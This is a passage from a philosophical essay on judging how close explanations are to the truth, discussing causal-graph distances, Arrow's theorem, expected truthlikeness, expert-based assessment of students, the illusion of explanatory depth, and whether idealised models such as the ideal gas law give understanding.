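Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, show that the structural intervention distance is one of a family of distances, each of which assumes a different way of using the graph. A more literal user, for example, might predict no effect wherever her graph has no chain of arrows from one variable to the other, and follow the recipe everywhere else. With the omission, she is right that stopping fires does not prevent droughts, but wrong about the effects of the drought and the undergrowth on the fire. She also scores 2, but both her mistakes differ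 from those of the recipe's user. The totals can differ too. If the drought had separately dried the undergrowth and helped the fire to spread, and the graph omitted the arrow from the drought to the fire, the recipe's user would get two predictions wrong and the literal user only one.

The literal user is a better model of a person who misunderstands the fire, because we want to know what follows from her beliefs, not what she could learn from unlimited data. We should be suspicious of the extra arrow's perfect score for the same reason. An arrow in these graphs allows for a direct influence without asserting one, so the graph with the extra arrow is compatible with the truth but less specific than the correct graph, which rules that influence out. Anyone with enough data can discover that the extra arrow makes no difference, because fires in equally dry undergrowth spread equally far with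 or without a drought.

Henckel and colleagues prove that, for their whole family of distances, a graph that contains every true arrow scores 0 no matter how many false ones it adds. Suppose that 40 variables have no influence on one another. A graph that connects every pair has 780 false arrows, yet its intervention distance is still 0. On Tichý's measure, by contrast, a forecast that rules nothing out scores badly.

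In the wildfire example, only one of the two people knew that the drought worked entirely through the undergrowth. The graph with the extra arrow describes the other person's view, so he gets a perfect score even though he understood the fire less well. Asking about two interventions at once would not lower his score as long as we assume that he has all the data, because he could get the answer from the data. To detect the difference between the two people, we have to ask what each can answer with the information they actually have.

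Peters and Bühlmann also count a prediction as wrong however small the error. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs (2023)* instead measures how far the predicted results of an intervention are from the true ones. As with Northcott's weights, overlooking the drought would then add more to the distance than overlooking a light wind.

### Combining several scores into one

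Peters and Bühlmann suggest penalising extra arrows by reporting a second number, the difference in how many arrows the two graphs have. Only the correct graph scores 0 on both. The extra arrow now scores 0 and 1, the omission 2 and 1, and the reversal 3 and 0. The extra arrow is still closer to the truth than the omission, but the omission and the reversal are incomparable, as Bill and Dana were, and their order again depends on the weights. The omission is closer if wrong predictions count double, and the reversal is closer if the difference in arrows counts double.

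One could try to avoid weights by going with the majority of dimensions. Suppose that Ida, Jon and Kim each have an account of the fire, and that we rank them from best to worst as follows:

- *Accuracy:* Ida, Jon, Kim
- *Completeness:* Jon, Kim, Ida
- *Evidence:* Kim, Ida, Jon

Ida beats Jon on two of the three dimensions, Jon beats Kim on two, and Kim beats Ida on two. So each understands the fire better than one of the others and worse than the other, and none of them understands it best.

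The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is a general problem, originally for elections. Suppose we want a rule that turns any set of voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking. The rule should place one candidate above another if every voter does, and its order of any two candidates should depend only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow showed that any rule that meets these conditions has a dictator, a voter whose preferences always prevail. *It Simply Does Not Add Up (2010)* applies the theorem to overall similarity, treating dimensions of similarity as the voters, and mentions the likeness of false theories to the truth as one of the ideas at risk. Morreau discusses a similar argument by Samir Okasha about choosing between scientific theories on several criteria.

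If we rank people by accuracy and use evidence only to break ties, the slightest advantage in accuracy outweighs any advantage in evidence. This ranking is hard to accept as a general account of who understands better.

In the debate about truthlikeness, Sjoerd Zwart and Maarten Franssen used Arrow's theorem to argue that no measure can be a real compromise between Popper's emphasis on how much a theory says and Tichý's emphasis on likeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Zwart and Franssen define the two approaches so narrowly that Popper's own definition doesn't fit the first and Tichý's averaging doesn't fit the second.

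Arrow's theorem applies only if all we know is the order on each dimension. *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow (2013)* concludes that deriving overall similarity from several aspects requires further assumptions about how to measure them. If the sizes of the marks are meaningful and comparable across dimensions, we can add them. *It Simply Does Not Add Up* argues that this is not enough, because more similarity in one respect does not generally make up for less in another, even when we can measure both.

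This seems right about accuracy and evidence, which have no common unit. It is less of a problem for correct answers to what-if questions, which we can count because they are all of the same kind. But the result depends on which questions we ask and how finely we divide them. If we add a variable to the chain between the undergrowth and the fire, there are twelve predictions instead of six. Someone who overlooks only the last arrow now gets three of the twelve wrong instead of two of the six, so her error rate falls from a third to a quarter, although she has missed the same sort of connection.

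Henckel and colleagues allow users to count only the predictions that interest them. A fire service may care only about whether wetting the undergrowth would slow the fire. Taken literally, the account with the omission leads to the wrong answer and the account with the reversal leads to the right one, so the reversal is closer to the truth for the fire service. An ecologist who wants to know whether droughts dry out the undergrowth would rank the two accounts the other way round.

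## Can closeness be judged when the correct explanation is unknown?

Tichý could count a forecast's mistakes because he stipulated what the weather was. Scientists and doctors usually have to judge explanations without knowing the correct one. Critics of truthlikeness argue that this makes the idea seem useless whether or not we can find out the truth, a dilemma set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If we can find it out, we don't need to know how close our theories are to it, and if we can't, we can't find out how close they are either.

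The first half of the dilemma is weak, because an examiner who knows the answer still needs a way to compare students who don't. The second half is harder to answer. We can learn some truths without knowing the whole truth, but they don't always bring us closer to it. Suppose someone believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets, when there are 8. She then learns that there are more than 7, and concludes that there are 100, which is much further from the truth than 7.

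The same can happen with explanations. A doctor may think that a patient with typhoid has either malaria or lead poisoning. A blood test correctly rules out malaria, so she settles on lead poisoning, although malaria was at least the right sort of cause, since it is an infection like typhoid.

### Estimating closeness

Niiniluoto's answer is that we can estimate closeness even if we can't observe it. No number of tosses proves how strongly a coin tends to land heads, but after a fairly small number we can be confident that the tendency is near the frequency we have seen. To estimate how close an account *A* is to the truth, we list the possible truths *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and work out how close *A* would be if each of them were the actual truth. We then average the results, weighting each by its probability on the evidence *e*:

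estimated closeness of *A* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> TL(*A* | *C*<sub>*i*</sub>) × P(*C*<sub>*i*</sub> | *e*),

where TL(*A* | *C*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the closeness of *A* if *C*<sub>*i*</sub> is true.

For example, suppose a patient comes home from a trip with a fever, and her doctor thinks she has either malaria or typhoid. Account A is that she caught malaria from a mosquito. Account B is that she picked up an infection on her trip and that it started in her gut. The closeness values are invented.

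| | Closeness if she has malaria | Closeness if she has typhoid | Estimate if malaria has a probability of 0.7 | Estimate if malaria has a probability of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Account B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The first estimate for account A is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.69. Account A has the higher estimate when the probability of malaria is above two thirds, and account B does when it is below that. A new test result can therefore reverse their order even though neither the accounts nor the patient's disease has changed. Account A's actual closeness is either 0.9 or 0.2, depending on whether the patient has malaria.

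Estimated closeness also differs from the probability that an account is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness*, a statement that rules nothing out is certain to be true but has low estimated closeness because it tells us nothing. An account can also be close when it is certainly false. There are eight planets, so "There are seven planets" is false, but no other wrong number is closer.

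As evidence accumulates, the estimate approaches the actual closeness if the possible truths differ only in which kinds of things exist and every kind that exists eventually turns up in the evidence. This is because the probability of the true possibility approaches 1. But philosophers have worked this out in detail only for simple languages that describe the properties of individual things but not the relations between them. Causation is a relation, so the result doesn't cover most explanations.

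The estimate also depends on the vocabulary in which we count mistakes. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" made one mistake in ordinary words but three in Miller's, while "cold, dry and windy" made two in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests weighting the distances by the probability that each vocabulary picks out the real features of the world. If that probability is *v* for the ordinary words and 1 − *v* for Miller's, the first forecast has an expected *v* + 3(1 − *v*) = 3 − 2*v* mistakes, and the second has 2. The first has fewer expected mistakes only if *v* is more than a half. Few people would doubt that the ordinary words pick out the real features of the weather, but in a young science it may be far from clear which features are real.

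### When the truth is not on the list

The doctor gave malaria and typhoid probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves no probability for dengue fever. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this kind of objection to inferring that the best available explanation is true, since it may only be "the best of a bad lot". More evidence may not help, because it may only shift probability among the options already listed. Hubert and Malfatti's doctor, who missed the alert about COVID-19, could have run any number of tests for pneumonia and bronchitis without getting any closer to considering the new virus.

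She could set aside some probability for "something else", but she would then need to know how close each account is to a truth that nobody has described. She can only consider the extremes. Suppose that "something else" has probability *c*, and that the probabilities of malaria and typhoid stay in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3. In the worst case for account A, its closeness to the unknown truth is 0 and account B's is 1. A then scores 0.69(1 − *c*), and B scores 0.66(1 − *c*) + *c*, so A is certain to stay ahead only if *c* is below about 3 per cent. If A's initial lead were 0.3 instead of 0.03, it would be certain to stay ahead as long as *c* was below about 23 per cent. Unconsidered alternatives therefore matter most when the accounts' scores are close.

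The history of science suggests that *c* is often large. Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, listed many theories that were successful in their time but that scientists now consider false. In the early nineteenth century, for example, Augustin Fresnel described light as a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. Siméon Poisson, who opposed the theory, worked out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, and took this as a refutation. François Arago then looked for the spot and found it, although the ether does not exist. If success is our main evidence for a theory, and successful theories have often turned out to be false, we should be less confident that the truth is among our current theories.

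Realists, who think that science tends to reach the truth even about unobservable things, can reply that a false theory may still be close to the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper came to see that a history of false theories could also be one of steady progress, and that the evidence could make it reasonable to think so. Physicists gave up the ether but kept much of the mathematics of waves, and many realists hold that the parts of a theory responsible for its success tend to survive like this. Laudan's examples are therefore a weaker objection to the claim that a theory is close to the truth than to the claim that it is true. But we identify the parts that survived by comparing the old theory with today's. A physicist in 1820 could not make that comparison, just as we cannot compare our theories with the physics of the future.

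Lipton gave van Fraassen a different reply. He argued that scientists use background theories to judge which of the available explanations is best, so they can rank explanations reliably only if those theories are mostly close to the truth. But scientists chose those theories in the same way, from earlier lists of available explanations. Anyone who grants that scientists are good at ranking explanations therefore has to grant that their lists have often included something close to the truth. This is a good argument about established sciences, but it is less reassuring for a doctor facing a new disease, who has few background theories to rely on. It also gives no way to tell which lists include an explanation close to the truth.

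Khalifa can avoid estimating closeness, because scientists can compare explanations in the way his account requires without knowing the ideal. A supervisor could check from the doctor's notes how many diseases she considered, which she compared and by what criteria. But Khalifa also counts how accurate a person's beliefs are and how easily they could have been wrong, and the supervisor can't judge either from the notes alone. A careful defender of the ether could have done very well on everything the supervisor can check and still been wrong.

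Khalifa allows a weaker standard in place of truth, but the difficulty remains. Van Fraassen's version, *empirical adequacy*, requires only that an explanation is right about everything observable. A theory of the ether could count as correct if all its observable consequences were true. But "observable" includes things that nobody has observed yet, so the evidence we have can't establish that an explanation meets even this standard.

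These replies justify the ordinary practice of preferring the explanation that has done best against serious rivals. But they justify saying how far it is from the truth only if we already have good reason to think the list of possible explanations is nearly complete.

### Scoring students against experts

In a classroom, somebody usually knows the answer, or at least much more of it than the students do. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have tried to assess students by comparing how they and experts relate the main concepts of a subject. Timothy Goldsmith, Peder Johnson and William Acton published an influential study of this kind in 1991. Johnson and Goldsmith (1992), in *Structural Assessment of Knowledge and Skill*, describe the method and its results:

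1. The researchers choose important concepts from the course, usually 24.
2. Each student rates how closely related every pair of concepts is. With 24 concepts there are 276 pairs, which takes most students about 45 minutes.
3. A program called Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network with links between closely related concepts.
4. The researchers compare it with a network made from the ratings of an expert, or from the average ratings of several experts.

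To compare the networks, they look at each concept's neighbours. Suppose a student links "memory" to "attention", "encoding" and "priming", while the expert links it only to "attention" and "encoding". They share two of the three neighbours that either of them chose, so the score for "memory" is 2/3. The overall similarity is the average over all *n* concepts,

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*S*<sub>*i*</sub> ∩ *E*<sub>*i*</sub>| / |*S*<sub>*i*</sub> ∪ *E*<sub>*i*</sub>|,

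where *S*<sub>*i*</sub> and *E*<sub>*i*</sub> are the sets of neighbours that the student and the expert give concept *i*.

In the 1991 study, students on a course about designing experiments rated up to 30 concepts. Ratings of five concepts had a correlation of 0.15 with course results and accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in them. Ratings of 30 concepts had a correlation of 0.74 and accounted for about 55 per cent. Johnson and Goldsmith report correlations of roughly 0.50 to 0.85 for 24 concepts across courses in cognitive psychology, programming and experimental design. The similarity of neighbours also predicted exam scores better than a direct comparison of the ratings did.

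Other researchers have had similar results. In 1975, Richard Fenker used a different method to compare students with the average of eight experts, and found that students' closeness to that average correlated with their grades in two courses, at 0.54 and 0.61. Davis, Curtis and Tschetter later found that Pathfinder measures predicted differences between individuals in an organisation as well as among students.

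Similarity to an expert clearly measures something that matters in a course, but it is less clear that it measures understanding. Johnson and Goldsmith would not want a perfect correlation with exam scores, because they doubt that conventional exams measure knowledge properly. They use exams only as a starting point for a new method. Agreement with exams can't be evidence that the method captures something exams miss.

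The networks also leave out much of what an explanation contains, because they record that two concepts are related but not how. Someone who thinks that dry undergrowth causes droughts may give the pair the same relatedness rating as an expert. She could reverse every arrow in the correct causal graph of a wildfire and still get a perfect score, even though she would be wrong about what would have happened if someone had watered the undergrowth. The method seems better suited to measuring whether a student grasps how the concepts in a subject are related than whether she understands why a particular thing happened.

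Experts can be wrong too. Johnson and Goldsmith found that the average of several experts' ratings usually predicts exam scores better than the course instructor's ratings alone, and they hope this will bring them closer to an ideal reference free of individual quirks. Averaging removes quirks but keeps the mistakes that experts share. Most chemists in 1770 believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. If eight of them had rated the concepts of chemistry, their average would still have linked burning to phlogiston, and a student who rightly doubted this would have lost marks.

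Even so, comparing students with an imperfect expert can rank some of them correctly. Suppose we compare causal graphs by structural Hamming distance, and the expert's graph is wrong about one pair of variables. A student who differs from the expert on one pair is wrong about at most two, while a student who differs on four is wrong about at least three. In general, if the expert is at distance *d* from the truth, the comparison correctly ranks any two students whose distances from the expert differ by more than 2*d*. A moderately good expert is therefore enough to rank Susan and Bill correctly, but may not be enough for Susan and another leading physicist. This method also can't give students credit for understanding something better than the expert does.

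Johnson and Goldsmith also describe two measures that need no expert. The first is *coherence*, the extent to which a person rates concepts as related when they share neighbours in her network. Coherence is lowest in naive students and rises through undergraduates who know the subject, graduate students and professors. The second is whether people give the same answer when they rate the same pair twice, which also correlates with exam results. These measures would be very useful where nobody knows the correct explanation, but they seem to work because people who learn an established subject also become more consistent about it. Kelp's sect founder, who invented his data and his theory, and a chemist who believed in phlogiston could both be perfectly consistent about a wrong explanation.

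### Judging one's own understanding

Without an expert, people might fall back on their own sense of how well they understand something. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people often overestimate their understanding, and called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. They first used examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to teach people a seven-point scale. People then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Next they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

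People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, films or procedures such as cooking pasta. This counts against the idea that people can judge how close they are to a correct explanation, since many explanations are about mechanisms. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied this overestimation in children, with 48 in each of three school years from kindergarten to fourth grade.

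One possible reason is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio waves carry sound. On this view, people asked how well they could explain a zip may instead give the high rating they deserve for knowing how to use one.

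People may also mistake others' knowledge for their own. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes a study in which Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about made-up phenomena. People rated their own understanding higher if they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the information was easily accessible. Made-up phenomena have no correct explanation, so the higher ratings could not have come from being closer to one.

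Later experiments make it less certain that ratings fall because people discover gaps in a particular explanation. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell both for the device people had explained and for the ones they had not. In a second experiment with 327 people, some copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, but only about half as much as the ratings of people who explained something. A third experiment, with 264 people, included snow, earthquakes, trade and immigration, and ratings again fell more among those who had tried to explain something.

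Copying out a description of a room can't reveal a gap in anyone's knowledge of zips, so part of the fall in ratings must come from something else, such as having more time to think or assuming that the researchers asked again for a reason. Wilson also mentions regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time. But regression would normally raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it wouldn't by itself explain why the average falls. The remaining difference between explainers and copiers suggests that explaining does make people more modest, though perhaps about their knowledge in general. The effect also seems to last, since people in Wilson's second experiment kept at least part of their new modesty for a week.

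More modest ratings are not necessarily more accurate. If trying to explain a zip makes someone doubt her understanding of snow, her new rating for snow may be too low, especially if she studies the weather for a living. To find out, somebody has to compare her explanation of snow with a correct one. The experiments show that people's confidence is a poor guide to how close their explanations are, but the experiments can't provide a better measure that works without a correct explanation.

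*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists are also subject to the illusion, even though they spend much of their time writing explanations. Heck (2026) goes further in one respect in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*. He thinks scientific explanations are always incomplete, because complete understanding would require knowledge of every variable and condition in a causal system. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which scientists record their hypotheses and plans before they see the data. A scientist who builds a formal model has to spell out each step, much as the participants had to do for a zip, and can then test the model's predictions. If a prediction fails, she learns that her explanation, or something else she assumed, is wrong, but not how wrong. Even a successful prediction could come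 from a false theory, like that of the ether.

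## Can a less accurate account give more understanding?

The theory of the ether was false, but it led physicists to a correct prediction. Cases like this raise a doubt about measuring understanding by closeness to the truth, even where we know what the truth is. Perhaps a false account can give people more understanding than an accurate one. The objection has three premises:

1. Idealised models and superseded theories give people real understanding, although they contain false claims.
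2. Sometimes they give at least as much understanding as a more accurate rival, or even more.
3. If understanding always rose with closeness to the truth, the more accurate rival would always give more.

So understanding does not always increase as an account gets closer to the truth. This holds even if the false account gives only as much understanding as the more accurate one.

Philosophers call understanding *factive* if it has to consist of truths, or at least mostly of truths. Catherine Elgin, a leading critic of this requirement, argues in *Understanding and The Facts* (2007) that it is too strict for contemporary science, which relies on idealisations and models that are strictly false. She calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods". She doesn't think just any falsehood will do, and, as Gordon (2019) notes in *Elgin on understanding*, she denies that understanding is "indifferent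 to the facts".

### Superseded theories

In an example that Ross (2021) discusses in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, Elgin holds that astronomers understood the cosmos better as they moved from Copernicus's theory to Kepler's and then to Newton's, although all three were false. Copernicus thought that the Earth moved around the Sun in a circle, Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and Newton's theory of gravity made the ellipse slightly irregular. Similarly, an eight-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, and a better one than if she thought they descended from butterflies, even though humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape.

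These examples support the first premise but not the second. Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out in *Non-Factive Understanding* that Copernicus's theory was more accurate than Ptolemy's but gave less understanding than Kepler's, which was more accurate still. Anyone who measures understanding by closeness to the truth would expect this. To challenge the measure, we need a case in which scientists have a more accurate account and still get as much understanding from the less accurate one.

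### One mole of carbon dioxide

The ideal gas law is *PV* = *nRT*, where *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas in moles, *T* its temperature and *R* a constant. Physicists can derive it by treating molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. Van der Waals's equation corrects for both assumptions:

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*,

where *a* represents the attraction between molecules and *b* the space they take up.

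For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 300 K (about room temperature), the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.0821 × 300 ≈ 24.6 atmospheres. For carbon dioxide, *a* is about 3.59 and *b* about 0.043 (in litres, atmospheres and moles), so van der Waals's equation gives 24.6/(1 − 0.043) − 3.59 ≈ 22.1 atmospheres, which is closer to the real pressure.

But which equation gives more understanding of why the pressure rises with temperature? If we heat the container to 330 K, the two equations predict almost the same rise.

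| | Pressure at 300 K | Pressure at 330 K | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 24.6 | 27.1 | 2.5 |
| Van der Waals's equation | 22.1 | 24.7 | 2.6 |

The main reason for the rise is also the same. Molecules move faster in a hotter gas, so they hit the walls harder and more often. According to van der Waals's equation, attraction lowers the pressure by 3.59 atmospheres at both temperatures, so it does not affect the rise. The size of the molecules makes the rise about 4 per cent steeper, because it leaves them less room to move. A student who knows only the idealised model therefore has nearly the whole answer, without two corrections to distract her.

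Someone who has mastered the van der Waals equation also has this answer, since she can set *a* and *b* to zero to recover the ideal gas law. She also knows why the pressure is about 22 atmospheres rather than 25, and why the gap would grow if the gas were squeezed into a smaller container. She gets more understanding from the more accurate equation, while a student who would get lost in the corrections gets more from the simpler one. So the example supports the second premise if we are asking how much a particular person understands from an account, but not if we are asking how much someone who could use it without difficulty could learn from it.

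### A defence of non-factive understanding

Doyle and colleagues, who include Khalifa, defend the objection in a way that doesn't depend on comparing these two equations. They think the comparison changes the subject, because an account that explains one equation need not explain the other. They take the ideal gas law itself as the thing that physicists want to understand, and consider the false assumption that gas particles do not interact. They argue that it meets three conditions:

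- The assumption is false.
- Accepting it gives physicists understanding of the law.
- Dropping it, or replacing it with something more accurate, would not give them better understanding.

"Accepting" here means using the assumption as a premise for some purpose, which people can reasonably do without believing it.

The assumption does its work in the middle of a short derivation:

1. Physicists start from the partition function, *Z* = Σ e<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>, a sum over all the states the gas could be in. *E* is the energy of each state and *k* is a constant.
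2. If the *N* particles do not interact, the sum splits into *N* equal factors, one for each particle. Each factor is proportional to the volume, because doubling the volume doubles the number of places a particle could be. So *Z* = *V*<sup>*N*</sup>*f*(*T*)<sup>*N*</sup>/*N*!, where *f*(*T*) depends only on the temperature.
3. The pressure is *kT* times the rate at which ln *Z* changes with volume. The only part of ln *Z* that depends on volume is *N* ln *V*, which changes at the rate *N*/*V*. So *P* = *NkT*/*V*, which is the ideal gas law.

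If the particles interact, *V*<sup>*N*</sup> is replaced by a very complicated sum over the positions of all the particles at once. The assumption that they don't interact is even inconsistent with the rest of the model, because without some interaction a gas could not settle into the equilibrium that gives it a definite temperature and pressure.

Doyle and colleagues recognise that physicists can also derive the law from a more accurate starting point, the virial expansion:

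*PV*/*NkT* = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + …

Here *B* comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, *C* from interactions among three, and so on. In a very dilute gas, *V* is so large that all these terms nearly vanish, which leaves the ideal gas law. This derivation shows why interactions make no difference in a dilute gas, while the idealised derivation shows more vividly that they make none. Both explain the law and can suggest new models, but the calculations are much easier in the idealised one. Doyle and colleagues conclude that the more accurate derivation does not clearly give better understanding.

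This conclusion depends on how much ease of calculation counts. Someone who follows the virial derivation can say what would happen if the gas were denser, which the idealised derivation leaves open. If being able to answer such questions makes understanding better, the more accurate derivation gives more understanding. The idealised derivation gives as much only if ease of calculation is itself part of understanding.

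Doyle and colleagues also object that the virial derivation is itself idealised, since it gives the law exactly only if the volume and the number of particles grow towards infinity. But real gases obey the law only approximately. To explain why a gas obeys it to within 1 per cent, it is enough to show that the extra terms add up to less than 1 per cent, which they can do in an ordinary container. And if some idealisation were unavoidable, physicists would have no account more accurate than the idealised one to compare it with. That would support the first premise of the objection but not the second.

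### Does the falsehood do the work?

Angela Potochnik thinks that idealisations help people understand *because* they are false. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik gives the example of biologists who use game theory to explain cooperation. They assume that successful strategies spread in proportion to their success, although in reality organisms pass on their traits through genes. Their explanation shows that cooperation can benefit everyone involved under a wide range of conditions, among bacteria as well as governments. An explanation that included the genetics of one species would be more accurate about that species, but it would no longer show this pattern. Elgin similarly argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) that scientists ought to neglect some features of the world, because too much information hides the patterns they need to see.

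Potochnik thinks this explains why scientists keep using idealised accounts when they have more realistic ones. The ideal gas law is enough for some projects, while others need van der Waals's equation. If scientists only wanted to get closer to the truth, she argues, they should keep working towards a single, more realistic account.

Strevens's reply is that when physicists set the forces between molecules to zero, they are really making a true claim, that these forces make no difference to whether the law is approximately true. Potochnik herself comes close to this when she says the biologists' assumption indicates that the way a species actually inherits its traits does not interfere with the pattern. If so, what the biologists learn from the assumption is true.

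But scientists also idealise things that do make a difference. According to Potochnik's *Idealization and Many Aims*, this helps them understand, as long as the difference doesn't matter for what they want to know. For example, a physicist who ignores attraction in the carbon dioxide leaves out something that lowers its pressure by several atmospheres. Strevens can answer that the physicist wants to explain the rise, and attraction makes almost no difference to that. This answer works provided that she is clear about what she is explaining. If she wanted to know why the pressure is about 22 atmospheres, ignoring attraction would be a mistake.

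### Only a convenience?

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, go further than Strevens. They argue that the false parts of an idealisation are only a convenience. In the gas case, they say, ignoring interactions makes the calculation easier and draws attention to the fact that interactions don't matter, but physicists could learn the same fact from the virial expansion with more effort. They add that physicists can learn this fact from the idealisation only because the more accurate derivation agrees with it. If the extra terms had not vanished, physicists who ignored interactions would have wrongly concluded that interactions were irrelevant.

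This is a change of mind for Khalifa, who had counted easy calculation and salience as valuable for understanding in the paper with Doyle and colleagues. Sullivan and Khalifa reply that illusions and prejudices can be salient too. They also imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending the particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The pretence helps these people, but it would be odd to say it has any value as an account of gases.

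Sullivan and Khalifa's argument would fail if we could use an idealised model to answer a question that we couldn't answer with any accurate one. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich thinks that some idealised models do allow this. In certain quantum systems, a particle is most likely to turn up near the paths that a tiny billiard ball would keep repeating. The particle can't follow such a path, because it never has a definite position and momentum at the same time. But Bokulich claims that physicists who use these fictional paths can answer what-if questions that they could not answer from quantum mechanics alone. Sullivan and Khalifa object that she doesn't name any such question. She does point out that physicists can solve the quantum equations only numerically, but they can still use numerical solutions to answer what-if questions.

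They suggest that people confuse understanding a phenomenon with understanding what a model says about it. They call the latter the model's *legibility*, and accept that a scientist may learn nothing from a model she can't read. An idealisation can therefore greatly affect how much a person understands without being part of what she understands, just as glasses can greatly affect how much she learns from a book without being part of what she learns.

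Elgin would reject the comparison. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she claims that "even an omniscient God would do well to deploy idealized models" to understand the patterns in how fluids flow or populations change. God has no trouble with calculations, so Elgin must think idealisations are more than a convenience. But an omniscient God would already know every truth about these patterns, including how closely each real fluid resembles an ideal one and why. God would also know all about the idealised models, so it is hard to see what God could learn by using one. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that Elgin's work makes more sense if falsehoods are valuable only as instruments, which would bring her much closer to Sullivan and Khalifa.

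### Closeness in content and closeness in benefits

The objection is most damaging if we measure understanding by how much of an account is true. By this standard, a student who switched from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation would always understand more, even if she could no longer work out why heating a gas raises its pressure.

We could avoid this result by judging what the physicist believes instead of the model she uses. When she treats molecules as points, she still believes that they have a size, and she is right that it makes little difference to what she is explaining. But this doesn't help with Copernicus, who believed his theory, or with the eight-year-old.

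The objection is weaker against Khalifa's original proposal, which compares what people gain from an account with what they would gain from a correct and good explanation. People can gain true answers from a false account. The ideal gas law, for example, gives nearly the right answer about what would happen if we heated the carbon dioxide by 30 degrees. Khalifa later argued that science aims at true answers to relevant questions rather than truth as such. On this view, scientists can have good reason to prefer an account with more falsehoods if it gives them more of the answers they need.

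Ross defends a similar view with the eight-year-old. By coming to believe that humans descended from apes, she probably also learns that humans have non-human ancestors, that they have a lot in common with apes, and that they changed gradually. All of this is true. Ross gives two reasons to think that her understanding consists only of these truths:

- If another child also believes that humans descended from apes, but thinks it happened overnight, he understands evolution less well. The two children share the false belief, so the difference must come from the true ones.
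- If two children already believe all the same truths, and one of them then comes to believe that humans descended from apes without learning anything else, her understanding does not improve.

The second case is more important because it separates the falsehood from everything the child learns through it. The same distinction applies to theories that were nowhere near true. The claim that the Sun circles a stationary Earth is not even approximately true, but Ross suggests that early astronomers who believed it also learned that many celestial bodies have regular orbits. That was progress over the myths in which gods moved these bodies.

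Others would give up truth as the standard altogether. De Regt and Gijsbers (2017), in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, replace it with effectiveness, roughly a theory's tendency to lead scientists to useful results, such as correct predictions. In an earlier paper, de Regt argued that what matters is whether scientists find a theory intelligible enough to make predictions with it.

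Judging a theory by its effectiveness may not be a real alternative to counting true answers. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher grants that the phlogiston theory at first fitted the evidence about as well as Lavoisier's theory did, but thinks that it could not account for new evidence in the 1780s. If an effective theory is one that has succeeded so far, believers in phlogiston at first understood burning about as well as Lavoisier did, then came to understand it less well without changing their minds about anything. If effectiveness also includes predictions that have not yet been tested, the phlogiston theory was never as effective as Lavoisier's, but then an effective theory is largely one that gives true answers.

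### When a false model gives false answers

The false models so far have mostly led to true answers to the questions that mattered, but the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation can do much worse. In the model, two types of people live on a grid, and a person moves to the nearest empty space if fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of their own type. The grid ends up segregated, even though nobody wanted to live only among their own type. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that the model is a poor explanation of segregation in Baltimore, which is partly the result of laws that prohibited integration.

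The hardest test is a city where such laws are the only cause of segregation and the residents don't care who their neighbours are. A visitor who knows only Schelling's model correctly expects the city to be segregated. But she wrongly thinks that it would have been segregated without the laws, and that it would have been mixed if the residents hadn't cared who their neighbours were. The second belief is wrong because the residents don't care and the city is segregated anyway.

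On both measures of closeness, she understands very little about why this city is segregated. On the benefits measure, she still gets credit for something else, which is knowing that mild preferences can be enough to segregate a city. This seems right, because she understands one way that segregation can come about but not why it came about here. She also predicted the segregation correctly, so the example shows why we have to count answers to what-if questions and not just correct predictions.

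Liquid helium is a harder case because the model is partly right and partly wrong about the same thing. Doyle and colleagues describe how physicists can treat liquid helium-4 as a gas of particles that do not interact, which is not even approximately true. The model predicts that helium will change into a new state when cooled to 3.3 K. Real helium does change, into a *superfluid* that flows without friction, but only at 2.17 K. Doyle and colleagues add that a less idealised account does not entail that this state exists. If they are right, the less accurate account yields an important truth that the more accurate one does not.

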